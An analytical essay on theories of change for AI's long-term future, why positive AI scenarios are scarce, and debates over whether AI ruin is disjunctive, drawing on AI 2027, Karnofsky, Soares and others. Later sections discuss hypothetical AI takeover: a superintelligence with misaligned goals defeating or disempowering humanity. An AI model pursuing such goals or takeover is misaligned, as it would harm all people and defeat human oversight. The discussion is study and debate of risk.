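# Improving humanity's long-term prospects: theories of change and the shortage of concrete positive AI scenarios

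## What a theory of change for the long-term future is

Some philosophers, researchers and funders try to improve how humanity fares over centuries and millennia. Many of them now focus on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), especially superintelligence, which would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. They think its arrival could determine whether people survive and, if they do, who holds power. To act on that belief, they need a theory of change, which is an account of how an action should lead, step by step, to a stated goal. Charities and governments routinely write such accounts, but writing one is much harder when the goal is centuries away.

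Writers have produced many detailed accounts of AI disaster and few of AI success. One of the best-known scenarios, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), follows a fictional company month by month as it automates its own research. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, say the story leads to human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, runs a project to encourage positive visions, which its page *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* describes as "in short supply". Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that people "can't even visualize what AI going well could look like".

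Researchers have to choose projects and funders have to allocate budgets now, whether or not they have a picture of what success would look like.

### From an action to the distant future

The Center for Theory of Change's *What is Theory of Change?* describes the method as filling in the "missing middle" between what a programme does and what it hopes to achieve. Planners set the long-term goal, then work back to the conditions needed to reach it. The Government of Canada's *Theory-Based Approaches to Evaluation*, a guide for evaluators, says the planner must set out the mechanism behind the links, the assumptions and the risks, as well as the sequence of results, so that somebody can check each link against evidence.

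Here is a short chain of this kind, built from one of Kokotajlo's recommendations in the interview with Rodriguez:

1. Action: engineers develop devices that show what a data centre is using its chips for.
2. Output: the devices work, and resist attempts to cheat them.
3. Effect on institutions: the United States and China, which do not trust each other, agree to slow AI development because each can now check on the other.
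4. Effect on the long-term future: superintelligence arrives after more years of safety research, and the chance of catastrophe falls.

The evaluation resource BetterEvaluation advises looking for where one outcome fails to produce the next. A more common break than the engineering comes between output and institutions, when the device works but no government wants the agreement it makes possible. The engineering is probably not the weakest step in this chain. Alexander expects the verification technology to take one or two years, and Rodriguez and Cox report a cost in the single-digit billions for the initial hardware.

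Even if governments sign the agreement, it has to last long enough to matter, and Astral Codex Ten gives reasons to doubt that it would. The nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. The planners behind the scheme think inspectors could trace about 98.5% of existing AI chips, and they calculate that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need somewhat more than a decade to become dangerous. The treaty would therefore provide only limited time, and the theory of change as written omits the necessary step of using that time to solve the technical problem of making superintelligence safe.

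The final link can't be tested in time to correct the theory. An evaluator of a bednet programme can count malaria cases a year later, but someone who claims that a treaty improves the long-term future can't measure its effects in the year 2500. They can gather evidence for the earlier links, but have to support the final one by argument alone.

The probability that a whole chain holds also falls quickly as links are added. If each of five links has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, all five hold only about a third of the time. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo's team gives its plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Together, these estimates imply a 4–17% chance that the plan happens and total catastrophe does not. An engineer deciding whether to join the effort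 needs to know how much her work would change that chance, which these estimates don't include.

### Catastrophe and hope, in terms of expected value

To say that an action improves the long-term future, one needs some measure of better and worse. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) shows that the simplest definition of an existential catastrophe, the extinction of our descendants, can misidentify when most of the value is lost. In its example, a totalitarian regime takes over the world and rules for thousands of years, with no chance of escape, until a supervolcano kills everyone. The simple definition counts the eruption as the catastrophe, even though most of what was worth having disappeared when the regime took hold.

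Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the concept of existential risk, had already widened the definition to include the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. This definition covers the regime, but it is unclear whether it still does when people have a slight chance of escape, because if they do escape, the loss was not permanent.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore turn to expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, and an existential eucatastrophe as an event after which expected value is much higher than before. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. Existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, and existential hope is the chance of an existential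 eucatastrophe. "Value" stands for whatever one cares about, so people with different ethics can use the same definitions even if they disagree about which events meet them.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), Hilary Greaves, another Oxford philosopher, makes the definition more precise by measuring the loss against the expected value of humanity's future. This is all the value that would be lost if humanity went painlessly extinct at once. She deliberately leaves "a large fraction" vague, and either 50% or 90% would be a reasonable reading.

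Using invented numbers, suppose the future has four possible outcomes, with extinction worth 0 and a flourishing civilisation worth 100. Consider two events. In one, a dictatorship takes over the world and leaves a 1% chance of escape. In the other, researchers find a reliable way to make superintelligence safe, and everyone adopts it.

| Outcome | Value | Chance today | Chance after the takeover | Chance after the safety breakthrough |
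|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing civilisation | 100 | 30% | 1% | 80% |
| Free but mediocre civilisation | 20 | 40% | 0% | 15% |
| Dictatorship to the end | 1 | 10% | 99% | 2% |
| Extinction | 0 | 20% | 0% | 3% |
| Expected value | | 38.1 | 2.0 | 83.0 |

Today's expected value is 0.30 × 100 + 0.40 × 20 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.20 × 0 = 38.1. The takeover destroys about 95% of that, so it is an existential catastrophe by either of Greaves's thresholds, even if nobody dies. The breakthrough adds 44.9, which is more than the original 38.1, so it counts as a eucatastrophe.

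The takeover is also a case of lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes practically impossible to reverse. Lock-in can be good, as a secure and lasting end to nuclear war would be. A small chance of reversal may remain. Greaves uses such a case, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape, to reject measuring disasters by the value of the best future still possible. That value would barely change, because the best future does remain possible, whereas expected value would fall sharply. If the unlikely escape then happened, it would itself be a eucatastrophe.

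Suppose the dictatorship is unbreakable from the start, but only its inner circle knows. When the public finds out years later, expectations for the future fall sharply. Greaves prefers to call the discovery evidence of a catastrophe that had already happened, rather than a catastrophe itself, because she judges an event by the difference it makes to the world's prospects, and bad news can leave those unchanged.

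Reducing existential risk and increasing existential hope are often the same project. Greaves imagines a development that would be hugely valuable and is neither nearly certain nor nearly impossible. Any action that made it more likely would both reduce existential risk and raise existential hope. In the table, work towards the safety breakthrough does both. Cotton-Barratt gives a similar example in a post about the report. Government that plans further ahead would be worth hoping for, perhaps because existential risk would fall once it was in place.

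When the chance of a flourishing future is already very high or very low, the possible gains and losses are very unequal. If the chance were 95%, no event could add more than 5 percentage points, but a takeover could still remove nearly all of it. Someone who expects a splendid future therefore has mostly losses to worry about, while someone who expects a mediocre one has more to gain.

### End state, route, forecast and goal

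Arguments about the future of AI often go wrong because people respond to a different kind of claim from the one that was made. An end state is the state of the world after a change is over, and a route is the sequence of events that leads there from today. A forecast is a claim about what will probably happen. A goal is something a person recommends trying to bring about, whether or not it is likely.

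*Five Worlds of AI*, by Aaronson and Barak, describes five possible end states, ranging from "AI-Fizzle", where the technology runs out of steam, to "Paperclipalypse". Aaronson and Barak decline to assign probabilities, so showing that one of the five is unlikely would not refute them. *AI 2027* is a forecast that includes the steps leading to an end state. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors say they aim for predictive accuracy. In a footnote, they deny wanting a self-fulfilling prophecy and say they hope that what they depict does not happen.

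In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a goal and a plan for reaching it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported it as a prescription from the people behind the previous year's dire predictions. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to hold back superintelligence until 2040. The announcement of *AI 2040* calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". Kokotajlo's own forecast is much darker. His median estimate is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, and he does not expect the world to solve the safety problems in time. This forecast is consistent with the recommendation, because someone can recommend a course of action without expecting others to follow it.

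"That will never happen" is therefore a good objection to a forecast but an incomplete objection to a goal. A plan with a 10% chance of success may deserve years of work if that work could raise the chance to 12%, but it may deserve none if nobody can change the odds. *AI 2040* includes a small theory of change for its own publication, which Alexander borrows from the economist Milton Friedman. Friedman held that real political change happens in crises and is shaped by whoever has a plausible plan ready. The hope is that readers will remember the published plan and a government will turn to it in an emergency. The weakest step is the assumption that a frightened government would choose this plan over something simpler.

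The more common error in hopeful writing is to mistake an end state for a route. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that visions of life after artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can) tend to lack a "theory of transition". They describe a stable arrangement but skip the dangerous years before it, when AI is advancing fast and it is unsettled who will hold power. To help people choose what to work on, a positive scenario has to describe both a good future and how the world gets there from today.

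*AI 2027* shows how hard the second part is. It has a hopeful ending and a disastrous one, and its authors found the hopeful one harder to write because they had to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the disastrous ending the only realistic path and finds the other full of "wildly optimistic miracles", in the sense of links that the author needs but cannot explain.

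Backcasting and threat models can both help with finding the links. Backcasting means starting from a desired future and working backwards to the steps that would produce it. The Future of Life Institute teaches it in a course where students design scenarios for 2035. A threat model describes how a particular catastrophe would come about, so that people can see where to interrupt it.

### Two explanations and four strategies

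There are two possible explanations for why there are so many accounts of failure and so few of success. Good futures may be hard to imagine and describe, so few people write them down even if many are achievable. Or there may be more ways to fail than to succeed, and the literature reflects that.

People choosing what to work on have four broad strategies. They can focus first on preventing catastrophe, until humanity reaches existential security, a state in which the risk is low and stays low. They can describe a good future and a route to it, then work toward it. They can aim for a good intermediate state, such as the philosopher William MacAskill's viatopia, from which society could find its way to a future close to the best feasible one. Or they can solve concrete problems one at a time without a blueprint, which the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering.

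## Why good futures are hard to imagine and describe

People have plenty of hopes for AI, even though writers produce few positive scenarios about it. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction about AI and identified four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
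| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: AI gives power over others | Uprising: AI turns against us |

Each hope depends on people keeping control of the machine, and the matching fear describes what could happen if they lose it. For example, people who control a machine that does all the work can enjoy a life of ease, but if they lose control of it, they may find that nobody needs them. In a lecture on the same subject, Dihal says the fears follow the hopes because only a machine with humanlike qualities could do what people hope for, and those qualities would also let it choose not to.

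Each of the four hopes is for one good thing, which falls far short of describing a society. Someone who hopes for a life without work has not yet explained who would own the machines, or what would happen to a person who wanted a job.

### The imagination gap

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) studied what happens when people try to go beyond wishing for a good future. They interviewed 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest, 30 in 2021–22 and 30 in 2024–25, before and after ChatGPT's release. They excluded science and engineering students and anyone with a job in IT because they wanted people without expert knowledge.

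Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes. The interviewers asked the student to imagine a negative and a positive long-term future with AI and robots, whether or not it was likely. They asked separately what the student expected to happen. This let Vicsek and Pinter distinguish what people can imagine from what they expect, since someone may easily imagine a robot war and still think it will never happen.

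Students easily came up with negative futures, such as civil war against robots, machine dictatorship and people with nothing useful left to do. About a third of them at some point just named a well-known film or series (one student's whole answer was "Like the Matrix!") and assumed the interviewer would understand.

Most of them had much more trouble describing the positive future. They hoped for better healthcare and education, or for robots to do the dishes, and then ran out of things to add. Some gave a detailed picture, but only a few could think of any hopeful science fiction to draw on. More than half said that the negative future was easier to talk about. The dystopias reorganised the whole of society and were usually set 100 to 200 years away, while the good futures resembled the present with modest improvements.

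Most students thought the film dystopias were exaggerated and improbable, and that a moderately good future, with robots making everyday life easier, was achievable, so pessimism doesn't explain the difference. Vicsek and Pinter conclude that the students wanted to imagine better futures but lacked the plots and characters to do so. They call this an "AI futures imagination gap" and trace it largely to science fiction. Of the 60 students, 50 brought up science fiction unprompted, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight referred to it.

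The sample is small and unrepresentative, and Vicsek and Pinter say that their results don't generalise statistically. Their finding that the dystopias were more vivid also rests on their own reading of the transcripts. More importantly, interviews can't show that films cause the gap. Bad futures may simply be easier to make vivid, which would explain both the students' answers and the films. Some evidence suggests that the available material matters, because students in the second wave relied less on films and more on their own experience with AI tools. But these were different students, and their good futures still looked much like the present. A better test would be to give some people detailed hopeful stories and see whether they then describe good futures more fully than people who weren't given the stories.

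### Dull, homogeneous and alien

Many writers have tried to describe a much better world. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that nearly all of them ran into the same problem. He looked for such descriptions and found that they tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien.

Descriptions of good futures sound dull because they leave out conflict. People get much of their satisfaction from overcoming difficulties, and they make friends by struggling through things together and by joking at someone's expense. The descriptions sound homogeneous because a specific picture has to show particular ways of living, and any one of these appeals to only a small part of the population. When a reader imagines everybody living that way, the place starts to feel totalitarian. The descriptions also sound alien because people value many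 things about their present lives that they could not easily list, so a fictional world always seems to be missing something.

Karnofsky's main example is *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's 1948 novel about a planned community, which he discusses through Wikipedia's summary. Its members work four hours a day, move freely between jobs, and spend the rest of their time on music, chess and tennis. He grants that almost every sentence describes an improvement on most people's lives, but he can't help picturing fake smiles and half-hearted tennis. Further details make the community less appealing to him. It raises its children collectively, treats personal thanks as taboo, and has counsellors who help members follow a code of self-control. By this point he finds it hard to tell apart from *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's 1932 dystopia.

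Huxley also imagined a rich and peaceful society that can arrange itself as it likes, but he meant readers to recoil from it. In his novel the state engineers and raises every child, and nobody chooses their own romantic life. Characters talk about strong emotions as a horror of the past. When an outsider, the Savage, demands danger, poetry and freedom, one of the world's rulers lists the harms that would come with them, including typhoid, and the Savage accepts them all. Critics often admire Huxley for turning a utopia into a dystopia. Karnofsky suspects that this took less cleverness than it seems, because any future world will worry readers in these ways once a writer describes it in enough detail.

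Some of the reaction to *Walden Two* may be a sound judgement about the place, though. A ban on thanking people is a reason not to live there, however well someone describes it. To show that the description is at fault, one needs an example of a good world that still sounds bad, and Karnofsky suggests our own. He thinks that to most people a thousand years ago, today's world would have sounded like a horrible dystopia, even though it is probably much better than theirs. That is plausible, but we can't check it by asking them.

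He surveyed several hundred people about the most appealing utopias he had found and some he wrote himself, and none averaged as high as 4 on a 5-point scale. The best score went to a world built around freedom, where people can do what they like as long as they don't interfere with anyone else. This surprised him because the respondents leaned heavily to the political left. A utopia centred on government did very badly. The winning description also promised that everyone would be rich, happy and surrounded by friends, which must have helped, but a version without those promises still came third.

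Single features scored much higher than whole societies. "No one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and the absence of racial and gender discrimination each scored at least 4.5. Arithmetic can explain part of this gap. If each feature of an imagined society appeals to 90% of readers, and liking one feature is independent of liking another, then a society with ten such features appeals in every respect to only about 35% of readers. Dystopias don't lose readers in this way as they become more detailed, because one terrible feature is enough to make a world bad. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* similarly observes that, when people envision futures with AI, they agree more easily on what counts as disaster than on what counts as flourishing.

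### Abstract or concrete

A writer could avoid these objections by leaving the details out. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick described a framework in which people form whatever communities they like and leave the ones that don't suit them. But readers can't picture life in a framework, so it doesn't move them much. Karnofsky sees a dilemma, because an abstract utopia is hard to visualise and a concrete one sounds dull, homogeneous and alien.

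His remedy, set out in the sequel *Visualizing Utopia*, is to describe several worlds ranging from conservative to radical and let readers find the point in that range they like best. The most conservative is today's world without cancer, which almost everyone would consider an improvement. Readers can then remove whatever else they think is plainly bad, such as hunger or racism. In the most radical world, everybody feels the greatest possible pleasure all the time, which many people would consider a dystopia.

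He describes a world between the two, where everyone is healthy and comfortable without having to work, and many people make art, games and scientific discoveries far beyond today's. One artwork is a "song" that begins with fifty simulated years of someone's life. The listener falls in love, marries, slowly loses the marriage, and then walks into a bar where a band is playing exactly the right tune. People in this world still compete, envy each other and fail at their careers. A slightly more radical version is the same, except that nearly everyone is much calmer.

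Finally, he imagines a waiting room with a door to each of these four worlds. People choose a door and decide how they will reconsider their choice, for example by returning to the waiting room after ten years. Anyone can also design another world and add a door to it. Karnofsky finds this arrangement fairly satisfying, although he doesn't find any of the four worlds satisfying on its own. It is close to Nozick's framework, except that Karnofsky has described some of the communities.

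It is unclear whether this works for other readers, because he did not survey anyone about these worlds. He also assumes as much wealth, technology and good policy as each world needs, so even a reader who thinks one of them is perfect does not learn how to get there.

His explanation of why radical worlds repel people suggests that the way a society reaches such a world matters more than he says. Someone from 300 years ago would find much of modern life horrifying, but might feel at ease with it after living through the changes one at a time. Attitudes to sex, for instance, have moved some way towards *Brave New World*, yet people who want to be monogamous still can be, because individuals made their own choices along the way. A description of an end state leaves out those choices, so the world seems to have been forced on everyone at once. A scenario that showed the intermediate steps might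 therefore sound less alien.

### The demands of storytelling

A plot needs conflict, which gives novelists and screenwriters another reason to avoid worlds where everything goes well. Several of the Budapest students made this point, and one told Vicsek and Pinter that a negative future has "more potential for drama or story" than one in which everyone is satisfied.

Hopeful fiction usually places its conflict outside the good society. Karnofsky thinks the most successful utopias today are probably *Star Trek* and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. Both are about advanced civilisations that keep encountering hostile ones, where most of the action takes place. Audiences therefore see more of what threatens the good society than of ordinary life within it. The leaders of AI companies nevertheless often cite the Culture as a model, according to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*.

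Stories need conflict, but this is less of an obstacle to writing a positive scenario than to writing a utopia. A positive scenario can cover the years leading up to a good outcome, which would be full of rivalry, narrow escapes and hard bargaining.

### Pressures within the AI field

None of this explains why people who think about AI for a living, and don't need to entertain anyone, also write so little about success. In *Positive visions for AI*, Rudolf Laine and Florence Hinder (2024) attribute this to the habits of the field. The AI safety movement began on a mailing list where Eliezer Yudkowsky and others discussed colonising the universe, but its ambitions shrank as the technology came closer.

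Laine and Hinder give three causes for the shortage of positive AI scenarios. People who think extinction is likely concentrate on avoiding it and give little thought to what would follow. People who work on policy keep quiet about the more extraordinary benefits because they don't want to look weird. Recent progress has also drawn researchers towards concrete machine learning problems and away from grand visions. Laine and Hinder think something similar happened at DeepMind and OpenAI, which began as hugely ambitious projects and now have products to sell. The "e/acc" movement, which wants technology to advance as fast as possible, took over the optimism, but they complain that its visions seem to stop at successful AI start-ups.

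Karnofsky found a similar gap outside AI when he looked for social scientists who study what kind of society people should aim for in the long run. The only relevant academic field he found, Utopian Studies, is rooted in literary criticism. When he asked participants at its annual conference why they had come, they commonly said it was nearby. Much of the discussion there was about dystopias, and people often used "utopian" to mean naive.

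Laine and Hinder offer their account as observers of the field, without figures, and its three parts don't all support the same conclusion. If policy researchers keep their hopes to themselves, then people have more positive visions than they publish, and the shortage is partly a reluctance to share them. Pessimists who give extinction a high probability have a good reason to work on that first, so whether their silence about success is justified depends on whether they are right about the risk. The habits of AI researchers also can't explain why students in Budapest, who had never worked in the field, had the same difficulty.

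### Disasters are hard to specify too

People who warn about AI are also accused of being too vague. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Michael Nielsen (2023) recalls an AI investor complaining that "doomers" never describe in convincing detail how things will go bad. Nielsen, a scientist who takes the risk seriously, finds the complaint understandable but thinks such detail is very hard to supply because of what he calls three persuasion paradoxes. He presents these as obstacles to settling the argument in either direction. They also suggest that bad futures, like good ones, are hard to specify.

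The most direct way to convince somebody that superintelligence could kill everyone is to explain exactly how, but publishing the explanation could be dangerous if it included, say, a cheap and easy recipe for an antimatter bomb. Careful people therefore leave out details, and critics then dismiss their scenarios as vague. This obstacle mostly affects accounts of disaster, because a writer who works out how AI could help to cure a disease has much less reason to hold back.

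A strong enough warning tends to prevent what it predicts. Nielsen imagines someone in the late 1930s or early 1940s publishing a truly convincing argument that nuclear weapons would ignite the atmosphere. Governments would then have been much less likely to develop and use the bomb. A convincing account of a good future, by contrast, may encourage people to bring that future about.

The remaining paradox is that any path to catastrophe a person can describe in full is, by definition, one that doesn't take superhuman intelligence to find. Novelists have the same difficulty with characters much cleverer than themselves, and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge called it "an opaque wall across the future". Nielsen's later essay *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) contrasts this with the warning that Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein brought to President Roosevelt.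 They could say which materials would undergo fission and how this would lead to a runaway process and an explosion. Nobody can yet do the same for a superintelligence's inventions, including good ones such as a medicine or a form of government that only it could devise.

Two of the paradoxes make disasters harder to specify than successes, and the third affects both equally. If these were the only obstacles, detailed accounts of success would be more common than detailed accounts of disaster.

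The puzzle largely disappears once we distinguish how vivid a scenario is from how well it explains what would happen. The student who answered "Like the Matrix!" gave a vivid picture but didn't explain who built the machines or why they rebelled, which is what the investor wanted to know. Work by Karnofsky and by Vicsek and Pinter supports the claim that bad futures are easier to make vivid and easier to get people to agree about. It doesn't show that anyone understands how an AI catastrophe would happen better than how a success would.

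People may also fail to describe a good route even when one exists. Nielsen points out that societies often solve large problems in ways that very few people anticipated. In the 1970s and 1980s many people expected population growth to end in calamity, but urbanisation, birth control and better food production mostly defused the problem. Someone writing in 1975 might have struggled to produce a believable positive scenario, but would have been wrong to conclude that there was no way out. Nielsen warns against confusing "I don't know of a solution" with "there is no solution". For decades he hoped that unexpected progress would make superintelligence safe as well, but by 2023 he thought this problem was rapidly getting worse.

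### What is in short supply

Hopeful accounts of AI circulate widely. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares three stories about AI, and only MIRI's is about catastrophe. The investor Marc Andreessen presents AI as a catalyst for human flourishing. DAIR, a research institute critical of the AI industry, wants communities to help design better futures, which may include rejecting AI. In *AI's impact by 2040*, a collection of expert predictions by Imagining the Digital Future, most experts wrote mainly about the challenges, but many also described likely gains.

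*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines two hopeful essays by leaders of AI companies and argues that too much optimism of this one kind crowds out alternatives. Futures in which other institutions lead the development of AI, or in which it proceeds at a different pace, are never discussed. Both essays promise a great deal to people in poor countries, who had no part in writing them.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* sorts the visions of people who think about the longer term into five clusters, with several left over. It criticises AI companies' favourite promises, such as curing cancer and solving energy, for not addressing the difficult questions about power and government. The more ambitious visions address those questions but mostly don't describe the transition to those futures.

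An organiser of a 2025 workshop on life after artificial general intelligence writes in *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes* that nobody has yet proposed an especially plausible path on which the world continues to respect human interests. To the organiser, the best plan still seemed to be to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". The speakers had plenty of ideas, including two scenarios for the near future, but the organiser found few of them believable as routes to such a world.

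*AI 2040*, which appeared the following summer, is the clearest exception so far, because it works through the transition step by step. The future it describes is far from a conventional utopia. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8% of Americans in the scenario are in paid work by the mid-2030s, and life is bewildering and socially chaotic even though the world has deliberately slowed down. The AI Futures Project spent most of its time for a year on the scenario. If a specialist team needs that long to describe one route in detail, there could be very few such scenarios even if many good outcomes are achievable.

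## Whether there are more ways to fail than to succeed

The other explanation for the shortage of positive scenarios is that there really are more ways to fail than to succeed. A good outcome might need many things to go right, while a single mistake could be enough to cause a bad one.

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gives the strongest statement of this view in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). He puts the chance that AI brings ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. People kept asking him how he could be so confident in such a narrow outcome, and he wrote the essay to explain that he thinks survival is the narrow outcome. He argues that ruin is disjunctive, meaning any one of several failures would be enough to cause it, while survival is conjunctive, meaning several things all have to go right.

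He groups the things that have to go right under three headings:

- The state of the world. There has to be some way of using an early artificial general intelligence (AGI) that prevents the world's destruction. A leading organisation has to know of it, accept it and have time to carry it out, which probably means a lead of several years or very cautious rivals. Governments must not get in the way.
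- Alignment, the technical problem of giving an AI goals that don't conflict with ours. Researchers have to see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study.
- The organisation that builds it. Its managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great time pressure, its staff have to notice warning signs, and nobody can leak the technology or leave to start a rival.

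The list omits deliberate misuse, because Soares thinks a world that had cleared all these hurdles would probably cope with it. It also omits a more important step. A commenter called titotal pointed out that a rogue AI would still have to defeat humanity, which Soares assumes without saying so. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the essay, replied that human reasoning is easy to beat. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, overtook 2,500 years of human study after about 72 hours of playing against itself. Bensinger calls this a strong hint but grants that it proves nothing about science in the physical world. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) treats this step as disjunctive too, because any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, could be enough for AI to outperform people. Including this step means that ruin also has more than one condition,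 since the AI must both have bad goals and be able to win.

### What correlation does to the odds

When success requires several independent conditions to hold, their probabilities multiply, like those of the links in a theory of change. If there are five conditions, each with a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is about 59%. With ten it is about 35%, and with twenty about 12%.

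If a single underlying cause determines whether all five conditions hold or fail together, the chance of success is 90%. Most real cases lie between this and full independence. For example, suppose there is an 80% chance that governments and companies are competent, in which case each condition independently holds 99% of the time. Otherwise, each independently holds 54% of the time. Any single condition still has a 90% chance overall, but all five now hold about 77% of the time.

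Soares accepts this. He thinks the conditions are correlated through humanity's general competence, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. However many problems he lists, the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about how competent humanity is. As an example with invented numbers, if success needs ten independent conditions, each with a 50% chance, all ten hold about one time in a thousand. But if there is a 10% chance that humanity becomes competent enough to meet all ten, the chance of success is at least 10%.

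His pessimism therefore depends much more on his view of human competence than on the length of his list. His main evidence is the American government's response to COVID-19, when it banned private testing and told citizens not to use protective equipment. That was a real failure, but one government's handling of one emergency is weak evidence of how a range of companies and states would handle a different one.

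Conditions can also work against each other. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a blog post about ways AI could go badly, points out that a remedy for one scenario can make another worse. Restricting powerful models to governments and trusted companies makes them harder to misuse, but it also concentrates power. Two conditions that each have a 50% chance will both hold a quarter of the time if they are independent, but never if whatever secures one defeats the other.

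### The same multiplication, used against doom

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog applied the 59% calculation to the opposite conclusion in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. He divided the route to catastrophe into five stages and estimated the chance that each goes badly, given that the earlier ones have:

- Somebody builds superintelligent agents: 90%.
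- Ordinary training fails to align them: 30%.
- More sophisticated methods also fail: 30%.
- Nobody shuts the systems down after a near miss: 40%.
- The systems are able to kill or disempower everyone: 80%.

These multiply to 2.6%, which he still regards as an insanely high risk of everyone's death.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, thinks the review commits what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. According to Harms, people who reason this way don't revise their estimates enough after supposing the earlier stages have happened, and they overlook other routes to the same result. They also tend to choose middling probabilities, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough stages.

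*Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a page on the Alignment Forum, illustrates the first of these errors with the forecaster Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each of the last two stages, even if he passed the first four. By late March Trump had passed those four, so Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets gave him 75%. A candidate who had got that far was probably stronger than Silver had assumed.

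Bentham's Bulldog answers that his estimates already take the earlier failures into account. If so, his multiplication is correct, and the disagreement is about the estimates themselves. Harms has a stronger case that the five stages leave out some routes to failure. They don't cover people using an obedient superintelligence to commit an atrocity, a risk Bentham's Bulldog separately puts at 8%, or a gradual loss of human influence to machines that outcompete us.

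*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* explains that people who list many routes to disaster can make the reverse mistake. If there are twenty independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one is about 18%. Somebody who slightly overestimates each route, at 5%, gets 64%. Few people do this calculation explicitly. They are more likely to say that the case for doom is disjunctive, which hides the overestimate.

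### Why the number of stories says little

The number of stories also depends on how finely people divide them. A novelist can turn one story about an AI takeover into ten by changing the weapon, but that doesn't make a takeover more likely. "Governments muddle through" is a single story, yet it could be more likely than all ten combined. So a collection of fifty disaster stories and one success story is not evidence that disaster is fifty times as likely.

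Some writers count possible minds instead of stories. They argue that an AI could end up with any of a vast range of goals, very few of which are compatible with human survival, so it will probably have one that isn't. *Counting arguments in AI safety* objects using Bertrand's paradox, which involves a circle, an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle, and a random chord (a straight line between two points on the circle). The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how you choose the chord. It is 1/3 if you choose the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. Each method spreads the chances evenly, but over different things. "Most possible goals" is ambiguous in the same way until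 somebody specifies the process that selects an AI's goals.

One commenter replied that friendly goals take up a tiny share of almost any reasonable list of possible minds. The post's author answered with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, yet evolution produces legs readily because they are useful. The outcome depends on how hard it is to build a training process that reliably selects for leaving people alive, which nobody knows yet. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) rejects such counting altogether. The post seems right to conclude, more mildly, that a count is some evidence, but that it is weaker the less it reflects how developers train their systems.

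### Four ways to survive

Soares asks what has to go right for people to survive, while Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask what has to be true for them to perish. The paper identifies two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and each can be false in two main ways. Survival here means that, over a few thousand years, humanity avoids extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to shape their own lives. A world that AI governs counts as survival if people keep a good deal of personal freedom.

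In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because AI can help to improve AI, and because millions of systems in charge of the economy and weapons might threaten humanity even if they were only human-level. Defenders of the plateau argued that larger language models would never learn to plan, and that developers would run out of human writing to train them on. The paper's evidence dates from 2024, and by late 2026 a plateau looks much less likely. AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, and it does a growing share of the research at the companies that build it. A barrier could still lie above today's systems, but it would have to appear soon and then hold for thousands of years, so a 5% or 10% probability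 of a plateau is easier to defend than 50%.

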